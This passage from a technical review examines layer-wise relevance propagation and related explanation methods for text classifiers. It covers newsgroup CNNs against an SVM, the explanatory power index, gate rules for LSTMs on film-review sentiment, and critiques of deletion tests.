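*She* is on the list partly because of how the researchers made it. They ranked each word by its highest score in any post, so one unusual post is enough to put a word on the list. The SVM's score for a word also covers all its occurrences in the post, so repetition can raise a word's rank much more easily on the SVM's list than on CNN2's. Horn and colleagues instead added up each word's scores over all the texts in a class, which favours words typical of the class.

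The names, by contrast, do help to identify the newsgroup. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library that includes this dataset, warns that signatures and quotations from other posts can make the task "too easy". Arras and colleagues removed the headers but do not mention removing signatures or quotations, so these are probably the source of many of the names. The documentation also warns that classifiers easily overfit to details of these posts and would not do as well on texts from another period.

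The names, like "Posting" in the earlier LIME example, reveal a fault in the classifier more than in its explanations. Convolutional networks can have the same fault, and one in a later test relied on the surname *Kolstad*.

CNN2 may still be less likely to rely on names. Its word vectors stayed fixed during training, and word2vec usually gives first names similar vectors. A filter that responds strongly to *Henry* would then also respond to many other first names, which occur in every newsgroup. The SVM can weight each name separately.

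Arras and colleagues saw no difference in quality between the word lists from LRP and SA. They then compared the top-ranked words within each of 1,165 test posts from sci.space, sci.med and comp.graphics.

| Words on which LRP and SA agree | CNN2 | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Top word | 81.9% | 50.9% |
| Top two | 42.6% | 23.1% |
| Top three | 15.8% | 7.3% |
| Top four | 4.0% | 1.6% |

The choice of method usually makes no difference to someone who only wants CNN2's most important word, but it matters much more for a full heatmap and for the SVM.

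### The explanatory power index

Arras and colleagues wanted a numerical comparison of the two classifiers, but they could not use word deletion. Removing a word from a bag of words has a different effect from replacing a word vector with zeros, so the resulting accuracies would not be comparable. They chose another criterion, under which one model is more explainable than another if its relevance scores are more helpful for a task that depends on meaning, such as sorting texts by topic. Their measure is the explanatory power index (EPI), and the procedure is as follows:

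1. Classify each test post and compute relevance scores with the predicted class as the target.
2. Combine the scores and the words of each post into one list of numbers, its document summary vector, and scale the vector to length 1.
3. Divide the vectors randomly into two halves. For each vector in one half, find the K nearest vectors in the other half and predict the true class that is most common among them.
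4. Repeat this for ten random divisions and average the accuracy for each value of K. The highest average is the EPI.

The networks have the same two kinds of summary vector as in the 2016 plots, with either one score per word or one per component. Let xᵢ,ₜ be component i of the vector for word t, Rᵢ,ₜ the relevance of that component, and Rₜ the relevance of the whole word. The formulas are

word-level: dᵢ = sum over t of Rₜ × xᵢ,ₜ

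element-wise: dᵢ = sum over t of Rᵢ,ₜ × xᵢ,ₜ

Suppose a word has the vector (2, 1) and its components have relevances of 3 and −1, so the word's total relevance is 2. The word adds (4, 2) to the word-level summary vector and (6, −1) to the element-wise one. Arras and colleagues suggest that the element-wise version can separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, because it keeps only the part of the word vector that is relevant to the class.

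The SVM's summary vector has one entry for each of the 70,631 vocabulary words. Each entry is the word's relevance score if the word occurs in the post and zero otherwise. Since each word has only one number, there is no separate element-wise version.

The researchers left out 25 posts with fewer than two words. They also built summary vectors without any classifier, either by giving all words equal weight or by using TFIDF. The results were as follows:

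| Weighting | CNN1 | CNN2 | CNN3 | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, element-wise | 0.8045 | 0.8076 | 0.8034 | – |
| SA, element-wise | 0.7924 | 0.7993 | 0.7931 | – |
| LRP, one score per word | 0.7792 | 0.7847 | 0.7793 | 0.7978 |
| SA, one score per word | 0.7773 | 0.7767 | 0.7739 | 0.7837 |
| TFIDF, no classifier | 0.6816 | 0.6816 | 0.6816 | 0.7592 |
| Equal weights, no classifier | 0.6208 | 0.6208 | 0.6208 | 0.6669 |

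The preprint has the same accuracies and EPI values as the published paper. Both versions also contain two-dimensional plots of the summary vectors, in which CNN2's element-wise LRP vectors form clear clusters by topic and the SVM's partly form a cross. In the preprint, Arras and colleagues took the plots as confirmation that the network was better in terms of "explainability". They changed this term to "subjective human interpretability" in the published version. A claim about people would need support from studies with participants, and neither version reports asking anyone outside the research team to judge the explanations. The plots are also a poor substitute for the heatmaps a person would normally see.

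### How large is the network's lead?

CNN2's best EPI is 0.0098 higher than the SVM's, or about 37 posts in each half of the test set. The difference was significant only at the 0.10 level, which means that if the classifiers were equal, chance would produce a difference this large in up to a tenth of such experiments. For their comparisons with TFIDF, Arras and colleagues reported significance at the stricter and more common 0.05 level. They describe CNN2's result as only slightly better than the SVM's. All ten random divisions used the same trained classifiers, so the test doesn't show whether CNN2 would still lead after retraining.

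The order reverses when each word has a single score, with an EPI of 0.7978 for the SVM and 0.7847 for CNN2. A heatmap shows only that single score and not the 300 separate scores behind it, so the result that favours the network depends on information that its heatmaps leave out.

But the reversal isn't good evidence that the SVM's heatmaps are better, because the two classifiers' summary vectors lie in different spaces. With TFIDF weights and no classifier, the bag-of-words vectors score 0.7592 and the word2vec vectors only 0.6816. Adding up hundreds of word vectors blurs the differences between them, while a bag of words keeps every word separate. The SVM therefore starts almost eight points ahead, and LRP adds less than four points to that start. CNN2's word-level LRP scores add more than ten points to the lower one.

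The index depends on the word vectors as well as the relevance scores, because the two are multiplied together, though Arras and colleagues describe it as depending only on the scores. A fairer comparison would use each classifier's word scores in both the bag-of-words and word2vec spaces. The researchers could add up CNN2's scores for each vocabulary word to make a bag-of-words vector, and multiply the SVM's scores by word2vec vectors, but they report neither combination. If CNN2 led in both spaces, its word scores would probably be more informative about the topic than the SVM's.

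CNN2's summary vectors contain 300 numbers instead of 70,631 and still give slightly better results, which could make them useful for searching or grouping texts. This practical advantage has little to do with whether people understand the explanations.

The table also shows LRP ahead of SA in every comparison, but by less than one might expect from the deletion tests. With one score per word, the lead is 0.0019 to 0.0080 for the networks and 0.0141 for the SVM. With element-wise scores, it is 0.0083 to 0.0121. Arras and colleagues do not report whether these differences are significant.

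### What the index measures

The summary vectors use the predicted class as the target, so they may reveal the classifier's prediction as well as which words were relevant. Suppose an "explanation" consisted of twenty numbers, with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class. Posts with the same predicted class would have identical vectors, and most of their neighbours would have the right label whenever the prediction was right. The EPI would be about 0.80, the same as the classifier's accuracy and very close to the best values in the table, even though the explanation identified no words.

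The SVM's real summary vectors contain a similar clue. If two posts have the same predicted class, a word that occurs in both has the scores wᵢxᵢ and wᵢx′ᵢ, leaving aside the bias. The weight is the same, so the scores have the same sign, and every shared word with a non-zero weight makes the two vectors more alike. If the predicted classes differ, so do the weights, and a shared word can make the vectors less alike. The vectors therefore tend to cluster by predicted class even when the posts share only ordinary words.

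For the networks, the clue is probably stronger in the element-wise vectors. As shown above, LRP is close to gradient × input for these networks. Let gᵢ,ₜ be the derivative of the class score with respect to xᵢ,ₜ. Replacing Rᵢ,ₜ with xᵢ,ₜ × gᵢ,ₜ in the element-wise formula gives

dᵢ ≈ sum over t of xᵢ,ₜ² × gᵢ,ₜ

A square is never negative, so the signs in the summary vector come from the derivatives, which depend on the target class's output weights. In the word-level version, each word vector keeps its direction unless the word's score is negative, which reverses it. This difference, which doesn't involve ambiguous words, could explain why the element-wise vectors do better. We can't distinguish between the two explanations from the published results.

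Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, describe a related problem with methods that explain one chosen class. If someone sees only the highest-scoring parts of an input, they miss the evidence against that class, which has low scores, so the class looks more likely than it is. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain". Without the word "denies", the estimated chance that the patient will return to hospital might rise from 55% to 80%. The paper proves that explanations of the predicted class can make that class look too likely. The EPI differs because it uses all the scores, including negative ones, but in both cases the choice of target class affects what the explanation seems to reveal about the text.

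Arras and colleagues sensibly used the predicted class as the target, because with the true class the vectors could have revealed the correct answer directly. The comparison also benefits from CNN2 and the SVM having almost the same accuracy, since an index that measured only the predictions would have given them almost the same value. The remaining gap must come from how the vectors are arranged, which the different spaces and the element-wise formula both affect.

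The EPI also does not measure the faults that the researchers found in the SVM's explanations, because scores that help to sort posts can raise it whether or not a person can see why those words are relevant. A high score for *henry*, for example, looks odd to a reader but could raise the EPI by helping to place a post near others from sci.space.

### Word order, word vectors and pooling

Word order does not seem to explain the difference in EPI between CNN2 and the SVM, although CNN2's filters cover two words at a time and the SVM ignores word order. Shuffling the words of a post would not change CNN1's class scores, because its filters cover only one word and max pooling ignores where in the text each filter has its highest value. Yet CNN1's EPI is 0.8045, which is 0.0067 higher than the SVM's and only 0.0031 lower than CNN2's. CNN3, whose filters cover three words, has a slightly lower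 EPI than CNN1.

This fits with evidence from other tasks. *Baseline Needs More Love* (2018) reports tests of simple models on 17 datasets. The models averaged word vectors or took their highest values, without using word order, and this often kept enough information for the task.

CNN2 and CNN3 seem to make some use of neighbouring words. When Arras and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words from correctly classified posts, the accuracy of both networks fell faster than CNN1's, whether they scored the words with LRP or SA. They call this weak evidence that the wider filters respond to combinations of words. The steeper fall could also simply mean that each deletion did more damage, because setting one word's vector to zero changes one window in CNN1 but up to two in CNN2 and three in CNN3. The wider filters made little difference to overall accuracy or to the EPI.

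The word vectors are a more likely source of the network's advantage. They were trained separately on other text, so CNN1 and CNN2 start with information about word meanings that the SVM lacks. A linear classifier could have the same advantage if its input were the average of a post's word vectors, but the study does not include such a classifier.

Max pooling is probably a bigger reason why CNN2's heatmaps are easier to read. Arras and colleagues think it makes them sparse. It also limits the effect of very common words. In CNN1, the second *the* in a post can't change any filter's highest value, since it has the same vector as the first. Almost every post contains at least one *the*, so its presence does little to distinguish newsgroups. In the SVM, each further *the* raises the word's TFIDF value before scaling, and even a slight difference in its frequency between newsgroups can affect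 the class scores.

Pooling can also leave repeats of a word uncoloured, as in the earlier example of *orbit*, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the prediction depends on a single occurrence. One could test how much pooling and preprocessing matter by training two more classifiers, a network that averages the filter values instead of taking the highest and an SVM that uses the TFIDF formula from the cancer study. One could then show people heatmaps from all four classifiers without revealing which is which.

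## Sentiment analysis with a bidirectional LSTM

The newsgroup classifiers could sort most posts largely by their individual words. Word combinations matter more in film reviews, where "funny" and "not funny" are opposite judgments. In a 2017 study of such reviews, Arras and colleagues extended LRP to a bidirectional LSTM, whose response to a word can depend on every other word in the sentence. They needed a new rule because an LSTM multiplies computed values together, and the earlier rules did not cover such products.

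### Dividing relevance at a gate

At each word, an LSTM computes six lists of numbers from the word vector xₜ, its previous state hₜ₋₁ and its previous memory cₜ₋₁:

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W₁hₜ₋₁ + U₁xₜ + b₁) |
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W₂hₜ₋₁ + U₂xₜ + b₂) |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W₃hₜ₋₁ + U₃xₜ + b₃) |
| Candidate value | gₜ = tanh(W₄hₜ₋₁ + U₄xₜ + b₄) |
| Memory | cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ |
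| State | hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ) |

Each W and U is a table of weights, and each b is a list of biases. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The × sign multiplies two lists entry by entry. The memory and state both start at zero.

The first four formulas are weighted sums followed by a fixed function, so LRP can treat them much like the layers of a convolutional network. The last two contain three products for each memory cell (one entry of the memory) at each word. With 60 cells in each direction, a sentence of 20 words involves 7,200 of these products. Unlike a sum, a product has no separate term for each contribution. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a candidate value of 0.4, the result is 0.2, but it would be zero if either factor were zero. One could credit all of the 0.2 to the gate, all of it to the candidate value,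 or some to each.

One factor in each product is always a gate. Arras and colleagues call the other factor the source, and their rule gives it all the relevance:

R(gate) = 0

R(source) = R(product)

They argue that the gate only sets how much of the source passes, and that LRP has already taken its value into account by the time relevance reaches the product. A single memory cell shows how. Suppose the forget gate is 0.5, the old memory 0.8, the input gate 0.5 and the candidate value 0.4. The new memory is

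c = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

If the cell has a relevance of 0.6, LRP divides it between the two products in proportion to their values, which gives 0.4 to the past and 0.2 to the new word. The gate rule then passes the 0.4 to the old memory and the 0.2 to the candidate value, and both gates receive zero. The input gate's value still affects the scores, because if it were 1, both products would be 0.4 and each source would receive half of the cell's relevance.

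LRP passes the old memory's share back to the previous word, where it divides it again in the same way. It splits the candidate value's share between the current word's vector and the previous state, in proportion to what each added to the weighted sum. Relevance passes through tanh unchanged. For the weighted sums, the researchers used a stabilizer of 0.001 and assigned each bias its own share of the relevance, whereas in the newsgroup study they had distributed the biases among the inputs.

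### Deletion tests on film reviews

Arras and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM that Li and colleagues had already trained and published, with word vectors of 60 components. Its data came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews in which both the sentences and the phrases within them have sentiment labels. On the 2,210 test sentences, the network chose the right one of five classes 46.3% of the time. With neutral sentences left out, it distinguished positive from negative with 82.9% accuracy. Many of its mistakes must therefore concern how strong an opinion is or whether there is one. The researchers warn that an explanation can only be as good as the network it explains, and that a more carefully tuned network might give better explanations. Their published code, *LRP for LSTM*, includes the trained network and the test sentences.

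The researchers ran the deletion tests on the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, deleting up to five words from each by setting their vectors to zero. The design otherwise matched that of the first newsgroup tests. Deleting words by their LRP scores lowered accuracy fastest on correctly classified sentences and raised it fastest on misclassified ones. On the misclassified sentences, SA did worse than random deletion, as it had on newsgroup posts and for the same reason. The researchers did not repeat the fairer newsgroup test, in which they deleted the words that supported the wrongly predicted class.

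The researchers also tried sharing the biases among the inputs, so that relevance is fully conserved from layer to layer. This version did slightly worse than the standard one, and they recommend against it. Conserving relevance fully apparently did not make the ranking of words more accurate, which fits the earlier worry that a shared bias adds relevance unrelated to the word.

### Words for "very positive"

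The researchers also computed scores for every test sentence with "very positive" as the target class and listed the words with the highest and lowest scores.

| LRP, highest | LRP, lowest | SA, highest | SA, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| funnier | wrong | broken-down | into |
| charm | n't | wall | what |
| polished | forgettable | execution | that |
| gorgeous | shame | lackadaisical | a |
| excellent | little | milestone | do |
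| screen | predictable | unreality | of |
| honest | overblown | soldier | all |
| wall | trying | mournfully | ca |
| confidence | lacking | insight | in |
| perfectly | nonsense | disorienting | 's |

LRP's highest-scoring words are mostly praise and its lowest-scoring words mostly criticism. SA's highest-scoring words tend to have strong meanings, but several are not praise, and its lowest-scoring words are nearly all function words. LRP's highest-scoring words also include *screen* and *wall*, which do not express approval. Since *wall* is near the top of SA's list as well, the cause is probably the network rather than LRP.

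In the newsgroup study, by contrast, the same kind of lists showed no difference in quality between the two methods. The classes may explain this. A word that strongly affects the score for sci.space is usually about space, so the sign of its effect adds little. But "very positive" and "very negative" are two ends of one scale, so a word like *lackadaisical* can strongly affect the score for "very positive" by lowering it. Squaring the derivative removes the sign, so a reader can't tell whether the word raises or lowers the score.

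In the heatmaps of individual sentences, SA also gave fairly high scores to the positive words *thrilling*, *master* and *must-see* when the target class was "very negative". LRP marked *waste*, *horrible* and *disaster* in red as evidence for that class, and *funny*, *romantic* and *thrilling* in blue as evidence against it. LRP also helps to explain some of the network's mistakes. The network classified "these are names to remember, in order to avoid them in the future" as positive, and LRP marked *remember* and *future* as evidence against the true class, "very negative".

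### Negation

In a linear SVM, apart from the bias, the LRP score of *not* for a given class has the same sign in every text, but in the LSTM's heatmaps the sign changes with the words that follow. For the target class "very negative", Arras and colleagues found positive scores on *not* and *n't* before favourable words such as *worth*, *funny* and *good*, and negative scores before unfavourable words such as *waste* and *horrible*. A negator therefore counted as evidence for the class when it negated praise and against it when it negated criticism.

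The formulas allow such a change in two ways. The backward half of the network processes *good* before *not*, so its candidate value for *not* depends on *good*. In the forward half, the candidate value for *good* depends on a state that *not* has changed, and LRP passes part of that value's relevance back to *not*.

A sensible pattern in a heatmap doesn't always match how a person would understand the sentence. The network correctly classified "Don't waste your money" as very negative, but *n't* had a negative score for that class, as if it softened *waste*. A reader would more likely see *don't* as part of the warning.

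The researchers chose all of these sentences as examples. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) looked for the same pattern in many artificial phrases. They took the 50 words that the same network classified most strongly as positive and the 50 it classified most strongly as negative, and put negators or amplifiers such as *very* in front of them. They then averaged the LRP scores, using the network's predicted class as the target.

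| Phrase | Target class | Average scores, in word order | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negator, positive word | negative | 2.5, −1.4 | 213 |
| Amplifier, positive word | very positive | 1.1, 4.5 | 347 |
| Amplifier, negative word | very negative | 0.8, 4.3 | 173 |
| Negator, amplifier, positive word | negative | 2.7, −0.3, −2.0 | 1,745 |

When a negator turns a positive word into a negative phrase, the negator receives a positive score and the word after it receives a negative one. An amplifier supports the same class as the word it strengthens, but with a much smaller score. The standard deviations are small (0.3 for the negator in the first row and 0.5 for the positive word).

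However, the averages describe only phrases that the network classified as expected. In the initial set of phrases with a negator and a positive word, it classified 60% as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. The researchers then kept only negators that produced a negative classification in at least 40% of cases, which left a list of *neither*, *never*, *nobody*, *none* and *nor* that does not include *not*.

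They left out negated negative words because the network hardly ever reacted to the negation. It classified 81% of these phrases as negative, 18% as very negative and only 1% as neutral. The blue *not* in "not horrible" is compatible with this, since a word can lower a class score without changing the predicted class. But the heatmaps do not show that the network understood double negatives.

Arras and colleagues also examined one misclassified sentence by rewriting it. The network classified "it never fails to engage us" as negative, and *never* hardly affected the heatmap. The network did respond to *never* in a shorter phrase, classifying "engages us" as positive and "never engages us" as negative. They suggest that the strong sentiment of *fails* outweighed *never* in the full sentence. In another test, the network classified "never a must-see film" as very positive, but replacing *never*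 with *neither* reversed the classification. The heatmap suggested where to look, but the rewritten sentences are better evidence because they show directly what changes the prediction.

### Where in the sentence the relevance falls

An LSTM's final state depends on early words only through a long series of updates, so one might expect early words to receive little relevance. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, worked out how LRP behaves in a simplified LSTM whose candidate values depend only on the current word. If T words follow a given word, its relevance is proportional to

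f₁ × f₂ × … × f_T × (input gate × candidate value at that word)

where f₁ to f_T are the forget gates at the later words. If all of them are 0.9, a word with 20 words after it keeps about 12% of the relevance it would have with forget gates of 1. At 0.5 it would keep about a millionth. The forward half of a bidirectional network should therefore favour the end of a sentence and the backward half the beginning.

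For the film reviews, Arras and colleagues measured this on the 1,104 test sentences with at least 19 words. They divided each sentence into ten equal parts and added up the absolute LRP scores in each. For the target class "neutral", the relevance collected at the last words each half of the network processed, so the total was almost symmetrical. For the other four classes, most of it fell in the second half of the sentence. The researchers suggest that longer reviews often begin by introducing the film and end with the strongest judgment.

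That may be right, but they did not check where in the sentences the judgments appeared. They used the same sentences for all five classes, so the exception for "neutral" must come from how the network computes that class score, not from a different structure in neutral reviews. They were also surprised that relevance spread more smoothly in the forward half than in the backward half, because the network's design is the same in both directions.

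### Other rules for the gates

The gate rule can be criticized as arbitrary, because conservation only requires the relevance of the gate and the source to add up to that of their product, and many divisions satisfy this. Ding and colleagues, who applied LRP to machine translation, divided the relevance in proportion to the two factors. In a 2019 comparison, Arras and colleagues tested this rule and two other alternatives, and named the original rule LRP-all because it gives the source all the relevance. The table shows how each rule divides a relevance of −0.2 between a gate of 0.5 and a source of −0.4, whose product is also −0.2.

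| Rule | Division | Gate receives | Source receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | everything to the source | 0 | −0.2 |
| LRP-prop | in proportion to the values | −1.0 | +0.8 |
| LRP-abs | in proportion to the absolute values | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| LRP-half | equally | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Under LRP-prop, the two values nearly cancel in the denominator (0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1), so both shares become large and the source gets a positive score for lowering the memory. In the sentiment tests, the researchers had to use a stabilizer of 0.2 for this rule, 200 times as large as for the others, to keep the numbers from growing too large.

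LRP can pass relevance assigned to a gate back to the words that set the gate's value. The choice of rule therefore determines how relevance is divided between words that supply content and words that control whether other content affects the prediction.

In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues argue for LRP-all using deep Taylor decomposition, which explains a value by comparing the actual input with a nearby input for which that value is zero. The gate is σ(z₁) and the source is tanh(z₂). Their product is zero only if z₂ is zero, because a sigmoid is never exactly zero. The nearest such point leaves z₁ unchanged. The gate is therefore the same at both points, and the source accounts for the whole difference in the product.

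The match is exact only if the source has no tanh. With z₂ = 2, the approximation treats the source's contribution as proportional to 2, while tanh(2) is only about 0.96. The argument also assumes that zero content is the right comparison. Comparing with an almost closed gate would be just as reasonable, and would give the gate some credit. The mathematics makes the rule less arbitrary by identifying the comparison behind it, but can't show that this comparison is the one a reader should want, so experiments are a better way to compare the rules.

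### Arithmetic with known answers

The 2019 comparison began with tasks so simple that the correct relevance scores are known. Each input is a sequence of numbers, two of which are in a separate component of the input vectors. An LSTM must add those two numbers, or subtract the second from the first, and ignore the rest. A good explanation assigns relevance only to those two numbers, in proportion to their values. For subtraction, the second number's relevance should fall as the number rises.

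For each task, Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs with one memory cell and 17 adjustable parameters each. They kept only networks that had learned the task almost perfectly, so that errors in the explanations would not come from errors in the networks. The test sequences had 13 or 14 positions. In the table, "first" and "second" are the correlations between each number and its relevance, and "share" is the portion of all relevance, ignoring signs, that fell on the two numbers.

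| Method | Addition: first | Second | Share | Subtraction: first | Second | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| LRP-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |
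| LRP-half | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |
| LRP-abs | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18% | 0.01 | −0.23 | 15% |
| LRP-prop | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |

Occlusion sets one input to zero and measures how much the output changes. Contextual decomposition, a method designed for LSTMs, separates the contribution of a chosen word or phrase from that of the rest of the text.

LRP-prop and LRP-abs did very badly, putting barely more relevance on the two numbers than the 15% or so they would get if it were spread evenly over all positions. Only LRP-all and gradient × input passed both tests. Subtraction is harder to explain because the network must keep track of which number came first, whereas for addition it can ignore the order. The researchers suggest that occlusion failed because the networks were never trained on sequences with one of the two numbers missing, and that contextual decomposition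 failed because its linear approximation is poor when gates are close to 0 or 1.

These tasks suit LRP-all in one respect, because they leave out inputs that mark the position of a number, and such markers would act through a gate. The researchers excluded them deliberately because it was unclear to them how much relevance a marker should receive. The tasks therefore test whether a method recovers the values that the network adds up, but they don't settle how much relevance to give inputs that work as switches. The researchers call the test necessary but not sufficient, which seems right.

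### The rival rules on film reviews

For a more realistic test, Arras and colleagues returned to the film-review network and the same 1,849 sentences, but deleted at most three words from each. This time they removed the words and closed the gaps, and they report similar results when replacing the words with zero vectors instead. They scaled the accuracy changes so that random deletion is 0 and occlusion based on class probabilities is 100.

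| Method | Correctly classified, highest scores deleted first | Misclassified, lowest scores deleted first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (probability) | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion (class score) | 96 | 50 |
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| SA | 35 | −18 |
| LRP-prop | 15 | 11 |
| LRP-abs | −1 | −1 |
| LRP-half | −3 | 3 |

On the correctly classified sentences, LRP-all and contextual decomposition were about as good as occlusion. The differences of a few points mean little, since the standard deviations in that column were as high as 16. This is a strong result for LRP-all, because occlusion computes its scores by nearly the same procedure as the test. Occlusion also needs a separate run of the network for every word, whereas LRP needs one forward and one backward pass. The three rules that give the gates a share of the relevance were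 hardly better than random deletion.

On the misclassified sentences, LRP-all had only half the effect of the best method. Occlusion based on the class score did no better, so the gate rule is probably not the cause. Both methods explain one class score at a time, while a probability also depends on the scores of the other four classes.

The researchers also plotted element-wise summary vectors of the sentences in two dimensions, as in the newsgroup studies. They judged LRP's arrangement the most orderly, with neutral sentences between the positive and negative ones. They used the true class as the target because the network's predictions were so often wrong, so the arrangement may partly reflect those labels.

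### Why gradient × input did worse

In the newsgroup network, LRP was nearly the same as gradient × input. In an LSTM the two differ, and the formulas show where. Suppose a product p = g × s has the relevance R = p × m, where m is the product's relevance per unit of its value. LRP-all passes all of it to the source:

R(source) = g × s × m = s × (g × m)

The source's relevance divided by its value is g × m. Ordinary differentiation gives the same number if the gate g is constant. Apart from the stabilizer, LRP-all therefore differs from gradient × input in two ways. It treats every gate as a constant, and it replaces the derivative of tanh with tanh(z)/z.

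The second change can be large. At z = 2, the derivative of tanh is about 0.07, while the ratio is about 0.48. Gradient × input would therefore give this value less than a sixth of the relevance that LRP-all gives it, even though the value contributes a lot to the state. The first change affects which words receive credit, because gradient × input also includes each word's effect on the gates.

Either change could explain why gradient × input scored 66 while LRP-all scored 97. Testing a version that fixes the gates but keeps the ordinary derivative of tanh could separate their effects, but the published comparison does not include one. It also omits SA with fixed gates, so the wide gap between LRP and SA on these reviews comes from a mixture of the sign, the word vector's length and direction, and the treatment of the gates.

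### What the gate rule can miss

LRP-all can fail to assign relevance to a word that matters only because it opens or closes a gate. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* demonstrates this with a simple game in which an agent moves along a line and collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a money bag. Arras and colleagues trained a modified LSTM to predict the final reward from a record of the moves. The network stored the fact that the agent had the bag and used it to open the input gate for coins. LRP-all assigned relevance to the coins but none to the bag. LRP-prop and LRP-half both assigned relevance to the bag, though they lost a small amount of relevance inside the network.

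In a film review, *not* could do the reverse of what the money bag does and close the input gate just before *good*. LRP-all would then give *good* a low score, but *not* would get no credit for closing the gate, so the scores would not reveal that the network had processed the negation. The large scores on negators in the averaged heatmaps show that the sentiment network did not handle negation through gates alone. However, the scores leave out any part that did go through gates, so they cannot be used to measure how large that part was.

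Arras and colleagues also report that LRP-all's results on the arithmetic tasks got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells. They suspect that the gates had begun to encode the numbers. The same can happen with one cell if the numbers to be added are all positive, which is a reason to be careful with the near-perfect correlations above. The film-review network has 120 cells, so the deletion tests are better evidence of how well the rule works there.

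### Sigmoids and double counting

Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed in networks with sigmoid functions. They suspect the cause is the ratio σ(z)/z, which becomes very large when z is near zero. They add that LRP can be used on LSTMs with an adjusted rule for products, and cite the 2017 film-review study. Their results are sometimes taken as broader evidence that LRP fails on LSTMs if the gates receive relevance. Poerner and colleagues understood them this way and adopted the rule that gives gates no relevance.

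Their finding fits the gate rule well. A standard LSTM uses sigmoids only in its gates, so a rule that gives gates no relevance never passes relevance through a sigmoid. The sources use tanh, for which the ratio is never greater than 1.

Ancona and colleagues also tested an LSTM on film reviews, but Arras and colleagues reject that comparison because it used ordinary differentiation at the products, which breaks conservation. In the memory cell above, differentiating 0.5 × 0.4 and multiplying by each factor's value gives 0.2 for the gate and another 0.2 for the source, so a relevance of 0.2 at the product becomes 0.4. This objection is fair, so the comparison is weak evidence about rules that do conserve relevance. The poor results of LRP-prop, LRP-abs and LRP-half are better evidence against giving gates a share of the relevance in standard LSTMs.

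### The same rule in a summarization network

LRP-all has been less reliable on a harder task, summarizing news articles. In *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019) applied it to a network with two LSTMs. The first, which is bidirectional, processes up to 400 words of the article, and the second uses attention weights to produce a short summary one word at a time. They made a separate heatmap for each of the first 50 words of every summary.

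The 50 heatmaps for an article were almost identical, even for unrelated words such as *the* and *investigation*, while the attention weights changed greatly from word to word. Removing the relevance that had passed through the attention mechanism made little difference. For an article about a plane crash, the summary repeatedly mentioned a video, but the heatmaps did not highlight the word *video*.

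To check the scores, Tuckey and colleagues averaged their absolute values over the 50 heatmaps and deleted words from the article. For one article, deleting the 7% of words with the highest averages reduced the summary to a repeated placeholder for unknown words, while deleting the 7% with the lowest left it largely readable. For other articles, it made little difference which words they deleted. They do not report how often each result occurred or compare either with random deletion, and the network's summaries were poor even before any words were deleted. Averaging may also have hidden differences that mattered for particular words. Still, the heatmaps that passed the test looked no more convincing than those that failed, so a reader could not have told from the colours which to trust.

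## Tests in which the important words are known in advance

Most of the evidence for LRP so far comes from deletion tests, which create texts unlike any in the training data. A network might misclassify such a text because it is unusual, even if the deleted words had little effect on the original prediction. Other tests use texts in which researchers have good reason to know, before computing any scores, which words the classifier relied on.

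### Does deletion measure lost evidence?

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a fall in accuracy after deletion is ambiguous, because the network may have lost information or the altered input may be unlike its training data.

The newsgroup results still count as evidence despite this objection. Random deletion also blanks out words, but it lowered accuracy much less than deletion by LRP score did. Deletion by LRP score also raised accuracy on misclassified posts, and making a text strange is unlikely to correct a mistake. Still, some blanks may disrupt a network more than others, so the strangeness of the altered texts could explain part of the difference between the methods.

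Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a stronger argument. If a trained network becomes less confident after someone replaces a few words, the replacement caused the change, even if a network with different training would have reacted differently.

Their own concern is that people misread the scores, expecting a word's score to reflect what the network learned from its data. But the network has learned nothing about texts full of blanks, so its response to them depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words by sentiment, and a researcher then replaces each word with a special mask token to see how the prediction changes. Every altered text is the same single token, which never occurred in the training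 data, so each word's score depends on a prediction that the data did nothing to determine.

Hase and colleagues' remedy was to add to the training data a copy of every text with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but it greatly changed the deletion results. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, they used random search to find the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Removing those words lowered the confidence of ordinary BERT models by 55.8 points and that of the specially trained ones by 31.6. Some of the difference may be because the specially trained models had learned to make better use of the remaining words.

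The ranking of the methods changed less than the size of the effects. Hase and colleagues compared LIME with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank text and the real one. LIME did better on all five datasets in their main table, with both kinds of training. They did not test LRP.

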